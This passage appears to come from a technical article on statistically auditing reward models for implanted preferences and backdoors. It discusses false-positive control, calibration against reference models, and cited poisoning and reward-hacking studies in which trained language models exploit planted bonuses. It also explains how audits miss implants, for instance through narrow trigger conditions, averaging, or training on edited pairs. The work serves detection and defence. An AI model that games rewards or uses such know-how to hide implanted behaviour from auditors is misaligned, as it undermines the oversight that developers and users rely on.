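The auditor can guard against false positives from natural preferences by testing whether the effect exceeds a margin instead of zero. If reference models never react to similar edits by more than 0.3 points, the auditor could subtract 0.3 from every difference before running the test. A natural sensitivity of 0.1 points would then almost never cause a false positive, and a larger sample would make a false positive even less likely. But an implant worth 0.5 points would be only 0.2 above the margin, so finding it with 90% power would take about 856 prompts instead of 137.

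### When implants are rare

Even with a 5% threshold, most flags can be wrong when few of the tested attributes are implanted. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 attributes, of which two are implanted and 998 have no effect. With 90% power, the auditor finds on average 1.8 implants and raises 998 × 0.05, or about 50, false alarms. About 3.5% of the flags (1.8 of 52) are therefore correct.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.005% here. This keeps the probability of any false positive arising by chance in the whole audit below 5%, but it also lowers power. With 137 prompts per attribute, the auditor would find each implant only about 17% of the time, so the audit needs 428 prompts per attribute.

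The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most k × 0.05 / 1,000, and flags the first k attributes.

Suppose the two implants have p-values of 0.00001 and 0.00008, and the smallest p-value among the other attributes is 0.001. Bonferroni flags only the first implant, because 0.00008 is above its threshold of 0.00005. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, the threshold for the second p-value is 0.0001, so both implants pass. The third p-value fails because it is above its threshold of 0.00015. If no later p-value passes either, the auditor flags only the two implants.

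These corrections address only false positives that arise by chance. The next table adds 100 natural preferences, each worth 0.5 points like the implants, and shows the expected number of flags when the auditor compares every attribute's effect with zero.

| Natural preferences | Rule | Prompts per attribute | Implants flagged | Natural preferences flagged | Chance alarms | Flags that are implants |
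|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% threshold | 137 | 1.8 | 0 | 49.9 | 3.5% |
| None | Bonferroni | 428 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.05 | 97% |
| 100 | 5% threshold | 137 | 1.8 | 90 | 44.9 | 1.3% |
| 100 | Bonferroni | 428 | 1.8 | 90 | 0.04 | 2.0% |
| 100 | Benjamini–Hochberg | 428 | 2.0 | 99.6 | 4.8 | 1.9% |

Bonferroni correction almost solves the false-positive problem if the reward model has no natural preferences, but otherwise 98% of its flags are still wrong. Nearly all of these flags mark real effects, but most of the effects are natural preferences rather than implanted ones. When natural preferences are present, Benjamini–Hochberg also lets in about five false alarms due to chance, which is more than the number of implants. This happens because its 5% limit applies to all flags together, and the many natural preferences count as correct discoveries.

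### What Reward Auditor found in ordinary models

Zang and colleagues' *Reward Auditor* shows how common significant shifts are in practice. They tested 26 popular reward models, none of them known to contain an implant, with ten kinds of edit. Five changed the prompt:

- adding quotation marks or other emphasis
- adding spaces around punctuation
- appending a meaningless username
- appending a meaningless web link
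- simulating typing errors

The other five replaced words with synonyms, lengthened the responses, formatted them in Markdown, translated them, or translated them and added detail and formatting.

For each edit, the reward model was tested for a drop in confidence, meaning its Bradley–Terry probability that the better response wins. A model fails only if the drop is statistically significant and its paired Cohen's d exceeds a margin set in advance.

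They also adapted the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the two groups of edits by dividing each cutoff by the estimated probability that an edit in that group has no effect. With ten tests, the cutoff for the smallest p-value is normally 0.005. If the estimated probability is 0.8 for prompt edits and 0.4 for response edits, the cutoffs become 0.00625 and 0.0125. This makes real effects easier to confirm in the group where they seem more common.

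Zang and colleagues report that 21 of 26 models (80.7%) failed at least one edit on ordinary chat, but their results table marks significant drops for 22. Translation lowered confidence significantly in all 22, synonyms in 20, and extra spaces around punctuation in only three. Far fewer models had significant drops on mathematics and code than on chat and safety, so the choice of prompts can greatly change how often an audit flags a model.

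An auditor who treated any significant shift as evidence of tampering would flag about four-fifths of these models. Noise explains little of this. In the table, 107 of the 260 combinations of model and edit are significant at the 5% level, compared with about 13 expected if none of the edits had any effect.

The results for meaningless text in the prompt are the most worrying for anyone looking for a trigger. The username significantly lowered confidence in 12 of the 26 models, and the web link did so in 13. An auditor who suspected the username was a trigger would have had a nearly even chance of wrongly confirming it in an ordinary reward model.

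Requiring a minimum effect size reduces false positives but still leaves too many. If the auditor counted only significant drops with a d above 0.5, conventionally a medium-sized effect, nine of the 26 models would still fail at least one edit. The number failing the username edit would fall from 12 to two. An auditor should therefore choose a separate margin for each kind of edit.

The rule also compares the estimated effect with the margin, without testing whether the true effect is larger than the margin. If a model's true effect equals the margin, the estimate will exceed it about half the time, however many prompts there are. Subtracting the margin before the significance test would reduce this rate to 5%.

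Zang and colleagues test only whether a reward model's confidence in the better response falls. Putting responses into Markdown clearly raised Skywork-V2-8B's confidence, with an effect of −0.489 (negative values mean a rise), and this didn't count as a failure. An implant could shift confidence either way, so a tampering audit needs a two-sided test.

To test whether their measure is a useful predictor, the researchers chose five reward models with low risk scores and five with high ones. They used each to train two language models, one in ordinary conditions and one with edited prompts and responses. GPT-4o then compared the two models' answers. The higher a reward model's risk score, the less often GPT-4o preferred the answers from the model trained with edits (rank correlation −0.881). The change in the reward model's accuracy was a much poorer predictor (correlation −0.261, not statistically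 significant).

This correlation is decent evidence that the measure identifies fragile reward models, though ten models chosen from the two extremes tend to give a stronger correlation than ten chosen at random. The experiment included no poisoned models, so it provides no evidence that the measure identifies tampering.

### Searching first and testing on new data

Auditors usually test many attributes and pursue the ones with the largest measured effects, which exaggerates those effects. Suppose an auditor tests 320 attributes that have no effect on the score, using 32 prompts for each, and the score differences have a standard deviation of 2 points across prompts. The attribute with the largest measured effect will appear to add about 1 point on average.

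Wang and colleagues guard against this by using separate data for searching and testing. Their program tried 320 attributes in each search, on batches of 16 or 32 prompts. It gradually narrowed the attributes to about ten, using the reward model's scores and the choices of the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The finalists then went through a validation round with new prompts and three rewriters. An attribute passed if the reward model significantly favoured it and the judge significantly disfavoured it, using one-sided t-tests at 5%. The Bonferroni correction counted only the attributes that entered this round, not all 320, which is valid because the search never used the validation prompts. The researchers say the correction may be too strict, but they gave priority to avoiding false positives.

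The researchers removed duplicates and attributes that people would not mind, which left 17 candidates from seven of the 20 topics. They ran a final test of these on new prompts and required an effect with at least two of the three rewriters, in case one had made a mistake. For each candidate, they ran a t-test for each rewriter, took the middle p-value and doubled it. They doubled it because, if only one rewriter's effect is real, either of the other two could still produce a small p-value by luck. They then multiplied the result by 17 and required it to be below 0.01.

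Suppose the three p-values are 0.00001, 0.0002 and 0.4. Doubling the middle one and multiplying by 17 gives 0.0068, so the candidate passes even though one rewriter's result was not significant. With a middle value of 0.0004, the result would be 0.0136 and the candidate would fail.

The seven candidates that failed the final test may not have been false alarms in the validation round, because the final test was also stricter. The ten that passed for both the reward model and the judge are very unlikely to be due to chance, but as far as anyone knows they are natural preferences, not implanted ones. The procedure therefore protects very well against chance false positives but hardly at all against natural preferences, except that it removes those the judge shares, such as a preference for clearer answers.

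An auditor can also use fewer pairs by testing in stages. Testing 1,000 attributes on 428 prompts each takes 428,000 pairs. Screening them at the 5% level takes 137,000, and about 52 attributes would pass. Retesting those on about 307 new prompts each, with a correction for 52 tests, adds only 16,000. But an implanted preference has to pass both tests, so the chance of finding it falls from 90% to 81%.

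### Setting the threshold with reference models

An auditor with K reference models can turn their comparison with the suspect into a p-value. The auditor counts the number of references, r, whose standardised effects are at least as large as the suspect's. The p-value is

p = (r + 1) / (K + 1).

If the suspect model is ordinary, it is equally likely to have any rank, so with 20 reference models its chance of ranking first is 1/21, or about 4.8%. The p-value can't be lower than this, however large the suspect's effect is. That barely meets a 5% threshold for one attribute chosen in advance. Testing two attributes with a Bonferroni correction would require 39 references, and testing 1,000 would require 19,999. Scoring more pairs doesn't lower the minimum p-value, because it depends on the number of models.

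In the experiment by Hahm and colleagues on the word "AI", the suspect's standardised effect was far above those of all four outside models, but with only four references its p-value is 1/5, or 20%. An auditor who assumes that ordinary models' effects follow a bell curve could instead compare the suspect with the four outside models using a t-test, which gives a p-value of about 0.3%. But four models are far too few to check that assumption, and it would be wrong if a few ordinary models had extreme preferences.

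A better way to handle many attributes is to treat the whole audit as one test. For each of the 21 models, the auditor measures how far its effect for each attribute lies above the average of the other 20, divides that gap by the usual spread between models for that attribute, and records the largest result. Without the division, attributes like length, on which ordinary models differ widely, would dominate. If the suspect has the largest recorded value, the p-value for the entire audit is 1/21, whether it covered ten attributes or 1,000. This method also accounts for the few odd preferences that every ordinary model is likely to have.

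All these calculations assume that the suspect would look like the references if nobody had tampered with it. This assumption failed for language models in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), which looks for triggers in the weight changes made by fine-tuning and sets its threshold using clean fine-tuned models. The method wrongly flagged two of six clean test models when their training settings differed from those of the references. Rescaling the weight changes to a typical size reduced this to none, and the method still detected every backdoor. For reward models, standardising the scores corrects for one such difference, but not for different preference data or a different underlying language model.

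The references should also come from varied preference data, or an honest model trained on other data could easily rank first.

Even a well-matched calibration set gives only an approximate threshold. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a detector for suspicious prompts, with a threshold set on 50 clean prompts to give 5% false positives. On 50 other clean prompts, the actual rate ranged from 5.2% to 7.6% across eight settings. A threshold set on twenty reference models would be even less precise.

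### Known clean and known poisoned reward models

The direct way to measure the false-positive rate would be to run the paired check on many clean and poisoned reward models and count how many clean ones it flags. No published study appears to have done this. Existing poisoning experiments include only a few clean models. Baumgärtner and colleagues mounted 24 attacks but had one clean baseline for each of their two datasets. Rando and Tramèr compared their poisoned models with one clean model of each size. These comparisons show that a test can separate a particular poisoned model from its clean counterpart, but they include too few clean models to estimate a false-positive rate.

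Other studies report false-positive rates for classifying individual inputs or preference pairs rather than whole reward models. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* describes a detector that classifies inputs as normal or manipulated. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which covers reward models for image generation, measures how well detectors identify poisoned preference pairs. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the detectors based on reward scores caught at most 8.6% of the poisoned pairs, compared with 5% for random guessing.

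Hahm and colleagues tried to detect tampering from a language model's responses. For each of 200 prompts, they sampled 512 responses and tested whether these formed two distinct clusters, one with higher rewards. The test was significant at the 1% level for 50 prompts with the tampered model and two with a clean one. Two is the number expected by chance in 200 tests, so the difference between the models is convincing. But when they used the test to identify which prompts contained the trigger, its false-positive rate was 56%.

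Bullwinkel and colleagues properly measured false positives for their trigger scanner, though on language models rather than reward models. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that researchers had trained to write a fixed hostile sentence, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but a scanner with a true false-positive rate of 20% would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 13 clean models.

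In *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), a detector for backdoors in classifiers did worse, raising false alarms on 12 of 48 clean models. The researchers point out that all their other experiments assumed the model had a backdoor, which a real auditor wouldn't know. Automatic repairs after the 12 false alarms lowered the clean models' accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on average.

Researchers would need to test at least 59 clean reward models without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the paired check's false-positive rate is below 5%. The models should differ in their preference data, underlying language models and training settings, and the researchers should fix the attributes, margins and thresholds before scoring any of them. Verhoeven and colleagues trained 50 reward models with a billion parameters each for their study of memorisation, so an experiment of this size is feasible, at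 least for small models.

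## What a positive or a null result shows

Suppose an auditor finds that adding Brightwell's name to a response raises a reward model's score. This is a fact about the scores. Whether someone tampered with the model is a question about its history, and the auditor needs four more claims to get from one to the other:

1. The edit changed only the candidate attribute.
2. The reward difference is not a product of chance.
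3. The difference is larger than clean reference models show on the same pairs.
4. No innocent cause in training explains it.

The auditor can test the first three by writing more text and scoring it with the reward model. The fourth concerns how the preference got into the model, which the auditor cannot determine from scores alone.

### From a reward difference to tampering

Every edit changes more than one thing, so the reward model may have reacted to something other than the attribute. The best way to address this is to vary everything else. If Brightwell's name raises the score in several wordings, with two rewriters and with exact edits, an unintended change could explain the result only if it were present in all of them.

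The auditor may still have described the attribute wrongly. When Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy searched for accidental biases on questions about invented events, their program generated the hypothesis that Skywork-V2-8B favoured a brief quotation from a named official. The researchers then tried a broader attribute, plausible false details of any kind, and found the 2.52-point rise described earlier. The quotation may have been a special case of this broader preference. If so, an auditor who suspected an implanted preference for quoting officials would have searched the training data for the wrong examples. It therefore helps to test broader and narrower versions of the attribute, such as any company name, any brand of descaler, and Brightwell's name in an answer unrelated to kettles.

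Chance is easier to rule out. An auditor who tried many attributes before finding a large difference can repeat the test on new prompts, with every choice fixed in advance.

The comparison with reference models can fail even if none of them shares the implant, because their developers may have trained them to ignore the attribute. Suppose ordinary reward models add 0.3 standard deviations for a confident tone, but the auditor's only reference adds nothing because its developer corrected the bias. An untampered suspect would then appear to have an implanted preference for confidence. Using references from several developers and asking people to judge the pairs both reduce this risk, but the comparison can show at most that the suspect is unusual.

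Innocent causes are the hardest to exclude. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that nobody can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data. In one experiment with image classifiers, they pasted hats onto training pictures of cats and left the labels alone. The classifier then leaned towards "cat" whenever they added a hat to a picture of something else. They also found that a tennis ball works as a trigger in a classifier trained on unaltered pictures, where adding a small one to another picture is enough to make the classifier choose "tennis ball".

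An attacker could implant a preference for Brightwell in a reward model by supplying honest comparisons in which the better answer happens to name Brightwell. Ordinary data would contain the same pattern if knowledgeable people tended to recommend Brightwell. The two datasets could be identical, in which case no test of the resulting reward models could show which dataset came from the attacker.

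This is correct, but auditors usually have some assumptions about what annotators prefer. Ordinary annotators are very unlikely to prefer harmful answers only when the prompt ends in SUDO, so that preference is strong evidence of tampering by itself. A preference for a popular company is weaker evidence because ordinary annotators might share it.

Khaddaj and colleagues suggest a more general assumption, that the planted feature is the strongest one in the data. A feature's strength is the gain from one more training example that has it, g(k + 1) − g(k), where g(k) is a model's average output on examples with the feature when k of its training examples have it. The output could be the margin by which the model chooses the right label. To illustrate this, they planted a red square in 1% of a collection of small images and trained 100,000 classifiers on random halves of the collection.

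They argue that any stronger feature would itself make a better trigger, so a defender has no reason to deal with the weaker one first. That is sensible for a developer who wants a safer model, but it doesn't help show that anyone tampered with the data. The assumption is also doubtful for reward models, in which an implant can be weaker than an ordinary preference. RankPoison, for example, shifted the preference for longer responses by less than 9 percentage points.

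### OpenAI's creature words

A preference that OpenAI trained into its models by accident could have passed every test except the one for innocent causes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company later traced the habit to its training for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so such mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

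To find the cause, OpenAI took answers its models had written during reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same problem that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality favoured the answers containing either word in 76.2% of the audited datasets. The company says it had "unknowingly" given high rewards to metaphors with creatures.

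The 76.2% is a share of datasets, not the size of the reward difference or a win rate over pairs. The answers were also naturally occurring, not minimal edits. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. A matched pair would separate the goblin's effect from that of playfulness by changing "a little goblin in your code" to "a little burglar in your code", which keeps the metaphor and the tone. If the reward difference remained, the reward would favour the creature itself.

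Suppose the preference did survive and an outside auditor had run the test. The edit would be clean, the result would hold on new prompts, and reward models from other companies would be unlikely to share the preference. The preference would even seem to have a trigger, since OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy instructions. The auditor's only mistake would be assuming that the preference had no innocent cause, and the scores would not reveal that mistake. OpenAI could discover it because the company knew what the reward was for.

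### Telling an accident from an implant

If a preference is specific to a target that somebody would profit from, that is useful evidence that it was implanted deliberately. When OpenAI looked further, it found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A poorly specified reward for playfulness could easily produce a group of loosely related words like these, and nobody profits from their use. A preference for praise of Brightwell but not of Larkfield would be harder to explain as a by-product of rewarding some general quality.

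A lack of specificity is weaker evidence that a preference was not implanted, because implanted preferences can also extend to similar targets. In *Best-of-Venom*, a reward model poisoned to favour criticism of Coca-Cola favoured the same criticism of Pepsi almost as often.

An auditor with access to the training data can look for examples that would teach the preference. Pairs in which a worse answer wins because it names Brightwell are suspicious, especially if they come from one account, one day or one template. But tampering doesn't always involve false labels. When Hahm and colleagues had people repeat the labelling in their experiment with the word "AI", the word appeared only in the preferred answer in 36.05% of pairs and only in the rejected answer in 1.31%. The annotators chose honestly, and the skew arose because the tampered language model had put the word in its better answers.

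A reward model can learn to favor the word even when the word is only weakly linked to quality. In a version where the answers with "AI" were only slightly better, 22.56% of pairs had the word in the preferred answer but not in the other. Choosing the best of 16 answers with the resulting reward model still raised the share containing the word from 11.0% to 33.2%. The share did not rise when answers with and without the word were about equally good. The labels will look the same whether or not someone arranged the link, so the auditor has to investigate the model that wrote the answers to find out.

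The developer can also retrain the reward model without the suspicious examples and repeat the probe. As a control, the developer retrains a second model after removing the same number of randomly chosen examples. If the preference disappears only from the first model, the suspicious examples caused it. OpenAI did something similar when it removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. It says this made goblins less likely to appear, but gives no before-and-after figures.

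Retraining cannot show whether someone implanted a preference deliberately, because an accidental preference would disappear too. To establish intent, an investigator needs evidence from outside the model, such as who supplied the examples, when they supplied them and whether anyone paid them.

Several pieces of evidence can still add up. The earlier invented audit had two implants and 100 natural preferences, so the odds that a real effect was an implant were 1 to 50. If the auditor finds that the preference is specific to one company, and this is ten times as likely with tampering as without, the odds rise to 1 to 5, a probability of about 17%. A second, equally strong and independent piece of evidence, such as a cluster of odd examples from one account, would raise them to 2 to 1, or about 67%.

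Proving that someone deliberately implanted a preference does not prove an attack. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) proposes planting preferences to catch companies that train on documents they promised not to use. A customer puts a rare marker in some documents and, when the marker is present, gives better feedback to answers that contain a distinctive pattern, such as a short sequence of emojis. If the company trains on these exchanges with the documents included, its reward model should learn to favour the pattern when the marker is present. An auditor who found this preference would be right that someone had implanted it, but that person would have been checking whether the company kept its promise.

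### How an audit misses an implant

A null result is also easy to overstate. The audit will miss an implanted preference if the auditor never tests its attribute. For example, testing for a bonus for Brightwell will not detect a bonus for another company. The audit will also miss a preference if the prompts don't meet its condition, as when it operates only on angry requests and all the test prompts are calm.

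Averaging can also hide an effect that occurs on only a few prompts. Suppose naming Brightwell adds 3 points, but only on the 2% of prompts that mention hard water. The average effect is then 0.02 × 3, or 0.06 points. If the differences have a standard deviation of 2 points, an auditor needs (2.927 × 2 / 0.06)², or about 9,500 pairs, for a 90% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. With 137 pairs, the auditor would have the same chance of detecting an average effect of 0.5 points, but only about a 10% chance of detecting this one, which is twice the false-alarm rate.

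An auditor who guessed the condition and tested only prompts about hard water would need fewer than ten pairs. Testing each topic separately is a compromise that doesn't require a correct guess. Suppose the prompts fall into 20 topics of equal size, and all the hard water prompts belong to household cleaning. They make up 40% of that topic, so the average effect there is 1.2 points. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, the auditor needs about 70 prompts per topic, or 1,400 in all.

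Looking for unusually large differences can require even fewer pairs if the edit otherwise barely changes the score. Suppose the differences on ordinary prompts have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Noise would then produce a difference above 2 points in about three of every 100,000 pairs, but nearly every hard-water prompt would produce one. With 150 randomly chosen prompts, the auditor would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one such difference. This does not work if the standard deviation is 2 points, because about 16% of ordinary differences would then exceed 2 points.

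Reporting a null result as an upper limit is more informative than reporting "no effect". With 400 prompts, a mean difference of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 2, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the average effect is below about 0.21 points. That limit is still consistent with a bonus of 3 points on 7% of prompts.

### Reward models trained on similar pairs

A reward model may also pass the probe because its developer trained it on pairs like the auditor's. *RewardExplainer* describes a way to correct accidental biases. The researchers kept the preferred response in each pair and rewrote the rejected one to add a superficial feature the reward model favoured. They then checked that the preferred response was still better and trained the reward model to rank it higher.

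Suppose a reward model is trained on pairs in which a rewriter has added a feature to the losing response. The model may learn that the feature is worthless, or only that responses with typical signs of rewriting should lose. An auditor's matched pairs also contain responses to which a rewriter has added a feature, so in the second case the model would pass the audit and still favour the feature in a language model's ordinary answers.

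There is some evidence that what reward models learn from edited pairs carries over unevenly to ordinary answers. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained five reward models on edited pairs mixed with ordinary data, as a comparison for their own method. They tested the trained models on a set of style conflicts built from human votes on chatbot answers. Accuracy rose from 20.3% to 35.3% for one reward model but fell from 50.7% to 48.2% for another.

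Corrections that adjust the scores directly raise the same problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (May 2026) points out that if an auditor tests a correction on the same texts the developer used to estimate it, the reward model is guaranteed to pass. The researchers re-tested a published length correction on five reward models. Across all responses to a set of general requests, the average absolute correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, four of the models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of those four the correlation was stronger than before the correction.

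These studies concern accidental biases, so it is not yet known whether such training would remove an implanted preference or only hide it. An auditor can reduce the risk by asking what corrections the developer made, and by using rewriters and wordings that the developer is unlikely to have used. It also helps to compare naturally occurring answers, as OpenAI did, because a reward model cannot pass that comparison just by recognising edited text.

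### A recall test with added biases

Researchers can estimate how often an audit misses a preference by adding one themselves and checking whether the audit finds it. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy did this for the first step of their search, in which a language model reads sampled responses with their scores and proposes attributes that the reward model may favour. They used three attributes that a simple program can recognise: an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headers, and lists. They added a fixed bonus to the reward model's score whenever a response had the attribute. The same reward model also served as the judge, with the bonus subtracted instead. They added random noise to both scores to represent everything else that affects them.

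The search often proposed the right attribute even when the bonus was very small compared with the noise. The researchers infer from this that the language model was not relying only on differences between high-scoring and low-scoring responses. Preferences for lists and cheerful openings are well-known biases, so a language model might suggest them with little help from the scores, but it would be much less likely to guess a preference for Brightwell.

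The attribute's frequency mattered more. The search did best when a good share of the sampled responses had the attribute and a good share lacked it, and it can propose only attributes that appear in at least some responses. The researchers made only ten attempts in each condition, so even ten successes would be compatible with a true success rate of 72%.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy conclude that their full search probably did not miss any obvious and pervasive bias. That seems fair, but an attacker would want an implant that is neither obvious nor pervasive. The test also covers only the step that proposes attributes, not the step that measures matched pairs.

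An auditor can adapt the idea without any training by adding a bonus to scores. For the hard-water case, the auditor could add 3 points to the score of every Brightwell version on 2% of the prompts and rerun the analysis. Repeating this with different random choices of prompts shows how often the audit would catch such an implant.

### Whether the language model learns the preference

A preference in the reward model does harm mainly if a language model learns it. If a reward model adds 3 points for a phrase, training under the idealised formula with β = 1 multiplies the phrase's odds by e^3, or about 20. The auditor's pairs and scores would be the same whichever language model is trained, but the effect depends on how often that model already used the phrase. A model that used it in 1% of its answers would end up using it in about 17%, while one that used it once in a million answers would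 end up using it about 20 times in a million.

*Reward Bias Substitution* proves a general result of this kind for corrections to biased reward models. It constructs four cases with the same reward model, the same correction and the same audited texts, but different language models at the start of training. Every score an auditor could calculate from those texts is identical in all four cases, even if the auditor knows the true quality of each response. After training, the correction works in one case. In another it improves quality but also shifts a second superficial feature, in a third it shifts such a feature without improving quality, and in the last it lowers quality. An auditor has to examine what the trained language models write to tell these cases apart.

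Several experiments suggest that some preferences have little effect. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a language model as the judge and added 0.5 to its score whenever an answer had a chosen feature. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a rigid format. They trained a small language model with each bonus on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering health questions. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings. It never exploited the bonus for blessings in the instruction tasks or for the format in the health tasks, and the researchers attributed this to how rarely those features appeared there.

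In *Best-of-Venom*, three of the 20 implants that passed the 82.8% mark never appeared in the language model's behavior. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of their planted patterns in both the reward model and the language model. On two datasets, the marker raised the reward model's score for an answer with the pattern by 0.48 and 0.53 points. After training, it raised the log-probability of the pattern in the language model by only about 0.08 and 0.12, which makes the pattern roughly 8% and 13% more likely. Chen and colleagues describe this as a transmission of 17–23%. That percentage is hard to interpret because it is a change in log-probability divided by a change in reward, and it depends on how strongly training optimizes for reward.

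Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy accept that some of the biases they found may never matter, because a language model hardly ever writes the text that triggers them. Triple spaces between words are a likely example. They still think these biases are worth knowing about, since it is hard to predict which ones a model will discover during training.

That caution is justified. Developers may train a language model in several rounds, each starting from the result of the last. Four rounds with the 3-point bonus would multiply the phrase's odds by e^12, or about 160,000, and raise its frequency from one in a million answers to about 14%. But training can reward the phrase only if the model writes it, and if each round used 100,000 answers, the phrase would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in the first round.

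A model's habit can spread beyond the condition in which training rewarded it. As mentions of goblins and gremlins increased under the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI thinks answers containing these words went back into its fine-tuning data, which made later models more likely to use them. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

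Wang, Hao and colleagues offer a way to predict which preferences a language model will pick up early. They calculated the odds ratio between having the favoured feature and completing the task successfully over the first 60 steps of training. If 20% of good answers and 10% of poor ones name Brightwell, for example, the ratio is (0.2 / 0.8) / (0.1 / 0.9), or 2.25. On the instruction tasks, the ratio was 1.09 for the favoured words, 0.86 for the format and 0.53 for self-praise, and the language model began to exploit them at about steps 116, 301 and 478 respectively. The evidence comes from only six successful settings, but the pattern makes sense because training on good answers also makes the features that accompany them more common. An audit that tracked the language model for only 300 steps would have missed the self-praise.

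Removing one preference from a reward model can also lead a language model to exploit another. *Reward Bias Substitution* trained a small Llama model against Skywork-V2-8B with a penalty on length. As the penalty rose from zero to 8 points per 100 tokens, the average answer shortened from 204 to 170 tokens. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither change. A developer who removed an implanted preference for length in this way could pass a new length probe and still have made the language model worse.

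*Reward Bias Substitution* recommends testing a corrected reward model with at least two language models, either by best-of-N selection or by a short training run, and tracking features other than the one corrected. Best-of-N takes less work because an auditor only has to sample answers and compare how often the attribute appears in a random answer and in the highest-scoring one. In Hahm and colleagues' main experiment, the share of answers with "AI" rose from 20% for a single answer to 60% for the best of 16.

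Such a rise shows what training is likely to produce, but not that the reward model favours the attribute itself. An auditor who ran only best-of-N would have suspected that the four outside reward models favoured the word "AI", although they penalised it in matched pairs.
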